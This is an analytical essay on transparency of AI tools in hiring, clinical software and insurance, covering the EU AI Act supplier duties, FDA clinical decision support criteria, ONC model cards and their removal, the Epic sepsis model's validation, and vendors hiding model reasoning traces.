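Builders can borrow from other templates in the meantime. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are for public bodies buying AI, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, complains that the revision barely changed their content, including the important clause on accuracy and robustness. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) is closer to the builder's problem. These sample clauses from the Society for Computers and Law include one on third parties that supply providers. The Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* covers data and cloud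 contracts and is easy to mistake for the missing terms.

### Confidentiality and its alternatives

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains why suppliers resist sharing more information. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a think tank on regulation, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents. Source code, internal documents and model weights may be trade secrets, which the Act's preamble says the duty to share should not compromise. Performance figures can also be commercially sensitive. A supplier with many customers could face a flood of speculative requests. If the duties seem excessive or uncertain, it may stop supplying builders of high-risk systems, including those in medicine, where AI could do a lot of good.

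This is a good argument for keeping weights and training recipes confidential. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the information that would help Amina's recruiter. A supplier could warn the builder a month before changing the model, or report that it performs poorly on CVs in certain languages, without revealing how it made the model. Schnurr himself thinks that suppliers must at least provide any information that is relevant to compliance and that the builder can't reasonably obtain itself. He also suggests that a builder may reasonably ask for more when the component has more influence on the system's risks, and a model that both reads and scores the CVs has about as much influence as a component can have.

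For more sensitive material, Schnurr proposes confidentiality agreements or disclosure to an authority or a trusted third party, which could check the information and give the builder an assurance. Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for using a trusted third party, so the builder and the model's maker would have to include one in their contract. Some builders have no contract with the model's maker because they buy access through a cloud service. Schnurr would have each company get what it needs from its direct supplier and pass it down the chain.

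He would also let suppliers prohibit high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it. That could leave a small builder with nobody to ask. An HR department that ranked CVs with a general-purpose chatbot might be worse off, since it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system itself. The chatbot's original provider would then have to cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

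Choosing an open-weight model reduces this dependence. The builder can keep one version for as long as it likes, repeat old tests exactly and use the methods that need access to the model's parameters. However, Punzi and colleagues cite benchmark studies in which closed models perform better, and they point out that open models are opaque too. The Code also exempts suppliers from the documentation commitments for models released under a qualifying free and open-source licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The builder might therefore receive very little documentation.

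The builder could also limit the language model to parsing applications and use a published rule to calculate the score. Older screening tools mostly counted weighted keywords, which made them comparatively transparent but poor at recognising meaning. A candidate who wrote "wages administration" might get no credit for payroll experience. The published rule might give 8 points for each year of relevant work, up to 40 points, and 20 for a certificate. It would be cruder than the model's judgement, but the recruiter could see that the system had credited Amina with five years too few, and correct the error without knowing anything about the model.

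## Clinical software whose basis a doctor can review

With a published scoring rule, Amina's recruiter could correct the score without understanding the language model. A United States law on medical software exempts some programs from regulation partly because doctors can check them in this way. If a doctor can review the basis for a program's recommendations, and the program meets three other criteria, the law does not treat it as a medical device, so its provider can sell it without first satisfying the regulator. By contrast, Article 13 of the AI Act requires systems to be transparent because they are regulated.

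### The four criteria

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, and it now stands in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it reads the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Software is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four criteria:

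1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record, clinical studies or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

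The first three criteria limit the kind of software that can qualify. A program that reads X-rays is a device however clearly its output is explained, and so is one that advises patients. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

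Only criterion 4 concerns what the user can see, and the statute does not say how much that has to be.

### What the doctor should see

The FDA has issued non-binding recommendations on how to enable a doctor to review the basis of the software's output. A provider may choose another approach if it still enables that review. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose and its intended users and patients. It should also identify the information the software needs, how to obtain it and the quality required. Finally, it should describe in plain language how the provider developed and validated the algorithm, including the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the findings apply to her own patients.

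That information describes the system as a whole. For each patient, the output should show the relevant details and any other facts or unknowns that bear on the recommendation, such as a missing test result. In the FDA's example of software that applies practice guidelines to kidney failure, the output describes how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria for each treatment. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first.

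Two of the FDA's examples are nearly identical, but the FDA classifies them differently. Both programs use a patient's diagnosis and demographic details to search a database of clinical studies, then rank approved treatments by the outcomes reported in those studies. Neither program supports an urgent decision, and the FDA assumes in both cases that the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies.

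The exempt program ranks cancer drugs. It shows how the studies were chosen, identifies the full reports, summarises the strength of each study and points out which ones most closely match the patient. It also gives the basis for the ranking and the warnings from each drug's labelling. The other program, which the FDA treats as a device, ranks treatments for depression. It shows the doctor which details it took from the patient's record, but doesn't make the full reports available, identify the closest studies or display the warnings.

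If the cancer program's first choice surprises an oncologist whose patient is 82, she can open the closest study, see that it enrolled nobody over 70, and choose the second drug. A psychiatrist using the depression program would have little except the ranking to go on, even if the two programs ranked treatments equally well.

Good test results don't make up for a basis that a doctor can't review. The FDA's examples of devices also include a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm that its developers trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The doctor gets a summary of the program's performance but can't tell exactly which information it considered, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

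### What changed in January 2026

The guidance replaced a version from September 2022. *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, preserves that earlier version, though the year in its title is wrong.

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One specific recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
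| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA lists some longer-term scores among the cases where it will not enforce |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Fail criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | Discussed mainly under criterion 3, with single recommendations as a likely cause | Discussed under criterion 4, without the remark about single recommendations |
| How the algorithm works | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the general approach, which may include the logic or methods |

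Lawyers disagree about how much the updates change. The subtitle of Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift.

For single recommendations, "significant" seems right. The new condition seems broader than it sounds, because one of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It is hard to believe that only one antibiotic would ever be suitable. The FDA argued in 2022 that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, and the new guidance gives no reason to think this was wrong. A doctor who sees a list at least knows what the alternatives are. The provider gets weaker protection than an exemption would give. As Mondaq notes, its software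 may still be a device, so the provider depends on the FDA continuing to choose not to act.

The new guidance still excludes time-critical software under criterion 4, as the 2022 version did, but was meant to drop the exclusion under criterion 3. National Law Review noticed that the criterion 3 exclusion remained in at least one place, possibly by oversight, and the reissue of 29 January deleted leftover wording of this kind.

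### When there is no time to look

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate it. If the program instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA will oversee, though the inputs are the same and the on-screen explanation could be too. A doctor considering the longer-term risk has time to read the validation study, but with the 24-hour prediction she may have to decide before she can read it.

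The FDA excludes urgent decisions under criterion 4 because a doctor is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for the software's advice, and because urgency makes automation bias worse. A doctor who can't adequately consider other information may follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her.

Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, attacked the time-critical test in 2022 as one of several additions with no basis in the statute, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*. None of the four criteria concerns urgency. A "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis appears in a separate provision of the U.S. Code, which allows the government to withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first publish its evidence and take comments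 for at least 30 days. Thompson's side could argue that Congress meant the FDA to use that procedure for hurried decisions. The FDA could reply that software doesn't enable a review if nobody has time to carry it out. That reply is fairly convincing under criterion 4. It was weaker under criterion 3, because urgency doesn't change whether the software is giving advice.

The test covers urgency that comes from the patient's condition, but not from a doctor's workload. Suppose that checking one recommendation takes 11 minutes, with two minutes for each of four references and three for the patient's record. A doctor who sees 24 patients a day and asks one question about each would need almost four and a half hours for checking. Because none of her questions is urgent, the software can qualify as exempt even though she will review few of its recommendations. The FDA's examples assume that the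 intended user has "sufficient time". The doctor's review depends on that time, and the hospital is responsible for providing it because the hospital, not the software provider, controls her schedule.

### A language-model assistant with references

The guidance doesn't mention language models, so applying it to one takes some argument. Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant which dose of a blood thinner to prescribe for a 79-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has poor kidney function. The assistant recommends the lower dose and cites the drug's labelling and a clinical trial. Suppose also that the labelling reserves the lower dose for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having poor kidney function. The man meets only the third, so the labelling doesn't support the recommendation.

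The doctor opens the labelling, sees that her patient meets only one condition, and prescribes the full dose. The check takes two minutes and requires no knowledge of the model. This is the kind of independent review that criterion 4 describes, provided the references support the claims that cite them.

The references would not show the doctor that a fact was missing, just as clause 4.2 did not show that the homeowner had an add-on for hidden pipes. The man might also take a medicine that interacts with the blood thinner, and the assistant might never have received his medication list. The FDA recommends identifying the inputs and flagging missing ones for this reason. A line reading "medication list not available" would help this doctor more than a third reference.

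The other criteria also cause difficulties. An assistant that accepts scans or heart traces fails criterion 1 for that function. Under criterion 2, the FDA accepts independently verified studies, guidelines and similar material, but a language model's answer may also depend on training text of unknown quality. Under criterion 3, "give the lower dose" is a specific treatment recommendation, so the provider would have to rely on the FDA's non-enforcement policy, which applies only when no other option is clinically appropriate.

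A chat with an AI assistant may also begin with information and drift into directing action. For example, an assistant that starts by listing three blood thinners could easily end by choosing one. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the same consultancy, which sells help with FDA submissions, picks out this warning from a paper the FDA published in August 2026 on medical devices that use generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

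Criterion 4 is hard for a general assistant to meet in full. The assistant has no defined patient population, and a high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of how good its dosing advice is for elderly patients with poor kidney function. Its references may also be inadequate. The depression program failed partly because it did not make the full study reports available, and a doctor given a link to a paywalled article would have much the same problem.

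The word "basis" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either the evidence for a recommendation or whatever caused the software to make it. These are the same for a program that simply applies a guideline, but a language model may cite labelling that played no part in its answer. The doctor in the example can ignore the difference, because the labelling and the record are enough to show whether the recommendation is right. The difference matters when the guideline recommends two drugs equally and the assistant prefers one, because the references don't explain the preference. The FDA seems to want some of both kinds of basis, since it counted the undisclosed "key variables" against the mammogram program.

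A narrow assistant could probably qualify, such as one that answers only non-urgent questions about blood thinners, searches a named collection of guidelines and labelling, shows the full passages, offers the reasonable alternatives, and lists the patient details it used or lacked. A chatbot that answers any medical question and adds a few links probably wouldn't meet the FDA's recommendations. But only the statute is binding, and the chatbot's provider could still argue that the links are enough to satisfy it.

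### The doctor in place of the regulator

The law in effect lets the provider choose between showing the doctor the basis of each recommendation and meeting the FDA's requirements for devices, which may include clearance or approval before sale. Opaque software is allowed, but the provider has to convince the regulator because the doctor can't check it. Software that supports urgent decisions or advises patients also remains regulated, because a hurried doctor and most patients are poorly placed to check its recommendations.

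This division of work is reasonable when the doctor's check is real. The oncologist with the cancer program knows things about her patient that no regulator could consider in advance, and useful software can reach her without a long review. Industry wants to keep this boundary, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asked the FDA not to apply its new framework to software that falls outside the legal definition of a device.

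The drawback of exempting this software is that a hospital may be using a product whose performance nobody outside the company has examined. A doctor who catches a wrong dose protects one patient, but she can't tell from her own cases that the software gets 3% of doses wrong across the country. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health-care organisations are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of such devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The organisations were commenting on regulated devices, but their argument applies even more strongly to exempt software, which the FDA does not evaluate.

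Few language-model products seem to have gone through medical device regulation. MedTech Dive says that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared one, UpDoc, in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational interface built around a fixed protocol, which may partly explain why the two sources disagree.

### Secret algorithms and unread references

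The FDA recommends that providers give adequate background information even if their software is proprietary. Providers may object that explaining an algorithm would reveal trade secrets, but a doctor rarely needs the code. The oncologist needed the studies and the reason for the ranking. The 2026 wording also lets a provider describe its general approach without giving the detailed logic. If even the main variables are secret, the provider can have the software regulated instead. For regulated software, according to Innolitics, the FDA is considering a confidential file in which model developers could disclose their architecture and the origin of their training data. Such a file couldn't support an exemption, because the doctor who has to review the software's basis wouldn't be allowed to read it.

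Automation bias is a more serious problem because it affects even doctors who have all the information they need. A reference can reassure a doctor who never opens it. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets criterion 4. That would be a good response if it applied to more cases, but a developer can currently follow the other recommendations without ever watching a doctor use the product.

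The exemption also doesn't depend on whether any review takes place. The statute concerns what the software is intended to enable, so a program can remain exempt even if every doctor accepts every recommendation without reading its basis. Defenders can reply that doctors can also follow a textbook without checking its basis, and that they are trained professionals who answer for their decisions. But a textbook doesn't produce a recommendation for a particular patient, so a doctor has to do some thinking to apply it. The government's power to withdraw an exemption would not fully solve this problem, because the statute tells it to consider whether doctors have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis, and doctors may have that opportunity without using it.

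A hospital can find out whether its own doctors review the basis for the software's recommendations. It could record how often they open the references, or give them 200 test cases in which 20 of the recommended doses are wrong. If they accepted 14 of the 20 wrong doses, the software would still be exempt, but the hospital would have good reason to stop counting a doctor's approval as a check on the dose.

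## Fact sheets and performance records for hospital AI

When doctors don't check individual recommendations, a hospital depends more on knowing how often its software is right. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required some software companies to supply this kind of information. The government has decided to end the requirement on 28 December 2026.

### What HTI-1 made vendors disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records software. The programme is voluntary, but most vendors have little real choice about taking part. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that doctors and hospitals need certified software to join a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of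 hospitals reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule ("Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability") in December 2023. It covers predictive tools, meaning technology that derives relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" (quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a typical example. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* expected the rule to cover language models too, if a certified vendor supplied them to support decisions.

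A vendor that includes such a tool in its certified software must give users a set of facts about it, which ONC calls "source attributes" and most people call a *model card*. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that this duty applies only to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that builds its own sepsis alert therefore gets no model card for it.

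Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule's removal, counts 31 source attributes for a predictive tool. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to reach a plain-language description through the software, on the screen or through a link. The table gives the main kinds of fact, with entries for an invented sepsis tool.

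| Kind of fact | Entry on the invented card |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | The records vendor, with its own money |
| Output and intended use | Risk of sepsis in the next six hours, for adults in hospital |
| Uses to avoid and known risks | Not for children; less reliable in the first hours after admission |
| Training data | 300,000 admissions to three university hospitals, including age, sex and race |
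| Validation and performance | 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the intensive care unit of a fourth university hospital |
| Maintenance | The vendor repeats the test every year |

Vendors must also manage the risks of their tools, but HTI-1 sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could meet the disclosure duty by truthfully describing a mediocre tool.

### Why the government is dropping model cards

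ONC proposed removing the requirement in December 2025 as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. After many objections, ONC removed only 14 in the final rule, which it published on 28 October 2026. The final rule still removed the model card requirement and the duty to manage risks.

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, had disputed the proposal in a February 2026 letter (California Department of Justice, 2026), which quotes ONC's four reasons for it. First, ONC said that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the cards, and that it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had ever looked at one of the facts on them. Second, no published research showed that the cards had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI. Third, companies outside the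 certification programme could sell similar tools without supplying cards, which certified vendors called unacceptable. Fourth, ONC expected a lighter burden to encourage innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The lack of evidence that the cards are used is only a weak argument against them. Vendors had been supplying them for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, and hospitals have little reason to publish reports of their use. ONC may also have been looking for the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some pointed out that the cards are mainly for a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. If five committee members read a card and reject the tool,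 no doctor will open that card, but it will still have affected the hospital's patients.

Bonta's evidence is also limited. An inquiry his office began in August 2022 found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the tools had been built. This shows that hospitals needed information, but not that the cards supplied it in a usable form. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important, but this is weak evidence because transparency is easy to endorse. Bonta is more persuasive when he argues that if hospitals find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them.

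One of his examples is a widely used tool for choosing patients for extra care. In 2019, researchers reported in *Science* that it underestimated the needs of Black patients. The tool predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for medical need, but Black patients had less access to care and therefore lower costs when they were equally ill. A card that listed "predicted cost" as the output and "finding patients who need more care" as the intended use would have given an attentive reader reason to ask whether the two matched. An accuracy figure alone might have falsely reassured the reader, because the tool could predict costs well and still choose the wrong patients.

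The cards also help hospitals meet a legal duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. Hospitals will still have that duty after the cards are removed.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital chain could probably insist on this, while a rural hospital with 25 beds may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change makes them responsible for vetting AI, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). They are unlikely to get a discount, since ONC assumes in its cost analysis that vendors will spend their savings on new technology rather than reduce prices. ONC has said it may revisit AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but it has not promised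 to bring the cards back.

### The same alert in two places

The invented sepsis card shows why a hospital needs more than an accuracy figure. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition for whom the tool raises an alert. *Specificity* is the share of patients without it for whom the tool raises no alert. Both are 90% on the card, but this does not mean that nine in ten alerts will be right.

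Suppose 20% of the patients in the intensive care unit where the vendor tested the tool had sepsis. The hospital that buys it wants to use it on general wards, where 5% of patients have sepsis. The results for every 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| | Intensive care (20% have sepsis) | General wards (5% have sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 45 |
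| Missed cases | 20 | 5 |
| Patients without sepsis | 800 | 950 |
| False alerts | 80 | 95 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 180 of 260, or 69% | 45 of 140, or 32% |

If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, the share of alerts that are right is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The tool works equally well in both places, but it produces more false alerts on the wards because more of the patients there don't have the condition. A nurse who moved from intensive care to the wards and trusted the alerts as much as before would be wrong about two in three of them.

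A hospital that knows its own rate of sepsis can do this calculation in a minute if the vendor discloses the sensitivity and specificity. But the calculation assumes that both figures stay the same on the wards, where they may differ. Patients in intensive care might have more advanced sepsis, which is easier to detect. If sensitivity fell to 70% on the wards, the tool would miss 15 cases per thousand patients instead of 5, and only 27% of its alerts would be right. To judge whether this is likely, the hospital needs to know whom the vendor tested and how closely those patients resemble its own.

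The hospital could also run the tool silently for a while and compare its alerts with what happened to the patients. This is the best evidence it can get, but it takes a lot of patients. Among 2,000 ward patients, about 100 would have sepsis, and a sensitivity of 90% measured on those 100 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. A small hospital could take a long time to see 100 cases, so small hospitals need the vendor's figures most.

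### The Epic sepsis model

A real sepsis tool caused this kind of trouble a few years before the cards existed. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a leading American vendor of health records software, though independent researchers had published little about how well it worked. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

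Wong and colleagues first measured how well the model ranked patients, using the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Differences in the patients or in the definition of sepsis could explain the gap, but a lower rate of sepsis alone could not, because this measure does not depend on how common the condition is.

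At an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). An alert therefore raised a patient's estimated chance of having sepsis from about 7% to 12%. The alerts were also often redundant, since only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly.

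Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it expected customers to do. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported, in Casey Ross's *Epic Overhauls Popular Sepsis Algorithm Criticized for Faulty Alarms*, that Epic had revised the model. The company now recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use. It had also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics. (A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order doesn't tell her much.)

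Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much such clues can inflate a model's score. They tested the earlier version of Epic's model, again at Michigan. The area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. A vendor could truthfully put any of these figures on a card, but only the last shows whether the model can warn a doctor who doesn't yet suspect anything.

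### Is good performance enough?

Some researchers think that a hospital should rely on tests like these and stop asking for explanations of individual outputs. The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because patients improved. Plausible medical theories have often been wrong. London concludes that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones could harm patients, and that regulators should ask for evidence that a system works reliably for a specified use.

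Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), argue that explanations of single outputs can also mislead. Their example is a heat map of the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced a model's diagnosis of pneumonia. The bright area might include the infected part of the lung along with much else, and the map can't show what in that area influenced the model. A doctor is likely to assume that the model used the same features she would have used. The researchers accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, but for decisions about individual patients they prefer thorough validation, including tests in other hospitals.

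Neither argument supports removing model cards. If hospitals are to rely on performance rather than explanations, they need to see the performance figures and know where they came from. HTI-5 removes the federal requirement to provide this information.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also has a low opinion of explanations, but she concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that always matched a model's behaviour would be equivalent to the model, making the original unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some cases. She argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure.

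A simple score is attractive because staff can correct it. qSOFA, a score for infected patients, gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more per minute, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and confusion. Two points indicate a high risk. If a patient scores 2 because someone typed 26 breaths instead of 16, the nurse can correct the score to 1, as Amina's recruiter could with a published scoring rule.

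Reading a model may also reveal faults that validation on old records would miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) described models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as at lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated these patients intensively. A model that had learned it would do well on past records, but patients could die if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home. London could correctly reply that the validation had tested the wrong use, but somebody has to notice that, and in this case the researchers noticed because they could read a model.

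However, a simple tool isn't necessarily accurate. The 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international group of specialists, recommend against using qSOFA as the only screening tool because it misses too many patients. Epic's model was also fairly simple, converting a weighted sum of a patient's details into a probability. Hospitals could not easily examine it because it was proprietary, and under Rudin's definition a proprietary model is a black box even if it is simple.

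Being able to read a model also doesn't always help people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model with all its weights were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting its large errors, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants weren't doctors making diagnoses, so the result doesn't refute Rudin. But it does mean that a hospital should test a readable model with its own staff before counting on them to correct it.

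Rudin's proposal is also harder to apply to images and free text, which have no short list of meaningful features. A hospital should choose a simple model when it performs as well as a complicated one, because the hospital can then check individual results without losing accuracy. If the simple model misses more cases of sepsis, being able to see why does little to make up for the missed cases.

### The alert on the screen

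Suppose the hospital has properly tested the sepsis tool on its own wards and knows that 32% of the alerts are correct (45 correct and 95 false). A nurse gets an alert for a man in bed 14. Untreated sepsis is dangerous enough to justify checking him, but the 32% figure, like the insurer's error rate, is the same for every case and can't show whether his alert is correct.

The hospital can calculate the share of alerts that are correct for patients more like this one. But if it has seen only 12 alerts for men over 80 with kidney disease, and 4 were correct, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 65%. Even a precise rate for a very narrow group would be an average over correct and incorrect alerts. To find out whether this alert is correct, the nurse has to examine the man, read his chart or order a test.

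Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for treatment, shows how much can depend on clinicians' review. In Texas, according to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals unchanged, they approved 22 of every 38 requests it had not approved. Medicare could use that figure to decide that a human should review every such request, but reviewers still had to open all 38 files to find out which 22 to approve.

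## Reasoning that commercial models hide or summarise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the reasoning traces of their closed models to themselves and offer customers a summary. A claims handler who doubts an assistant's rejection of a claim for a flooded kitchen, and wants to read the trace behind it, can't do so if the assistant runs on one of these models.

### What a paying customer receives

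Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models as of 25 November 2026, states that customers never see the raw trace. They can get a summary, but on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 they must request it, because the default setting returns an empty field. An insurer that never changed the setting could have thousands of refusals on file with no reasoning for any of them. Responses also carry an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the insurer's software can't read but can send back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety, and that part arrives only in encrypted form.

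OpenAI had similar arrangements on 22 November 2026, when its most capable model was GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers could not see the reasoning text, and they received an encrypted copy if OpenAI wasn't storing the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, as of 4 June 2026, customers can request a summary, though they may first have to verify their organisation. That version of the page was written for GPT-5.5, but undated documentation from the hosting company Vercel shows how to request a summary from the later GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, as of 24 June 2026, also describes summaries as optional and off by default.

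| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Open-weight model run by the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | No | No | No | Yes |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models | On request | The deployer can make its own |
| Encrypted reasoning | If OpenAI isn't storing the conversation | Yes | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Count of reasoning tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | The deployer can count them |

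A customer who asks for a summary may still not get one. Google warns that the summary field can be empty, for instance after a simple request. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply apparently from the company's staff called such omissions "known and expected", particularly when the model had access to tools. By then, OpenAI had improved the process for its GPT-5 models. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, also undated, a developer using Gemini 3 Pro Preview reported that summaries had suddenly stopped arriving for requests that used to return them.

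All three companies charge for the full trace. In an example from OpenAI's June documentation, a response has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer would pay for all 1,186 tokens and could read at most 162 of them. Anthropic also reports a count of reasoning tokens (*Extended thinking*, as of 24 September 2026). An insurer can use the count to notice that its average claim now takes 9,000 reasoning tokens instead of 1,000, but it can't find out why, and it has no text to check the count against.

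Anthropic used to disclose more of its models' reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (Social Science Research Council, June 2025) called Anthropic's policy the most transparent among the developers it compared, because Anthropic showed the full reasoning. As of 27 October 2025, Anthropic still returned full traces from the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but customers who needed them from Claude 4 models had to contact its sales team.

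### Models whose traces anyone can read

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read everything the model writes. *What Is Reasoning*, a developer's blog post from August 2026, explains that a reasoning trace is ordinary text. Training teaches the model to put its working in one part of the response and its answer in another, and software separates the two. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, works this way. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, an undated OpenAI guide, says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer the raw text "for the time being".

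A deployer doesn't necessarily need its own hardware to see a model's reasoning. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models for customers, explains in undated documentation how to receive the reasoning text along with the response. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the full traces of its R1 model to all users. The Social Science Research Council reports that this was very popular and put pressure on Western companies to do the same.

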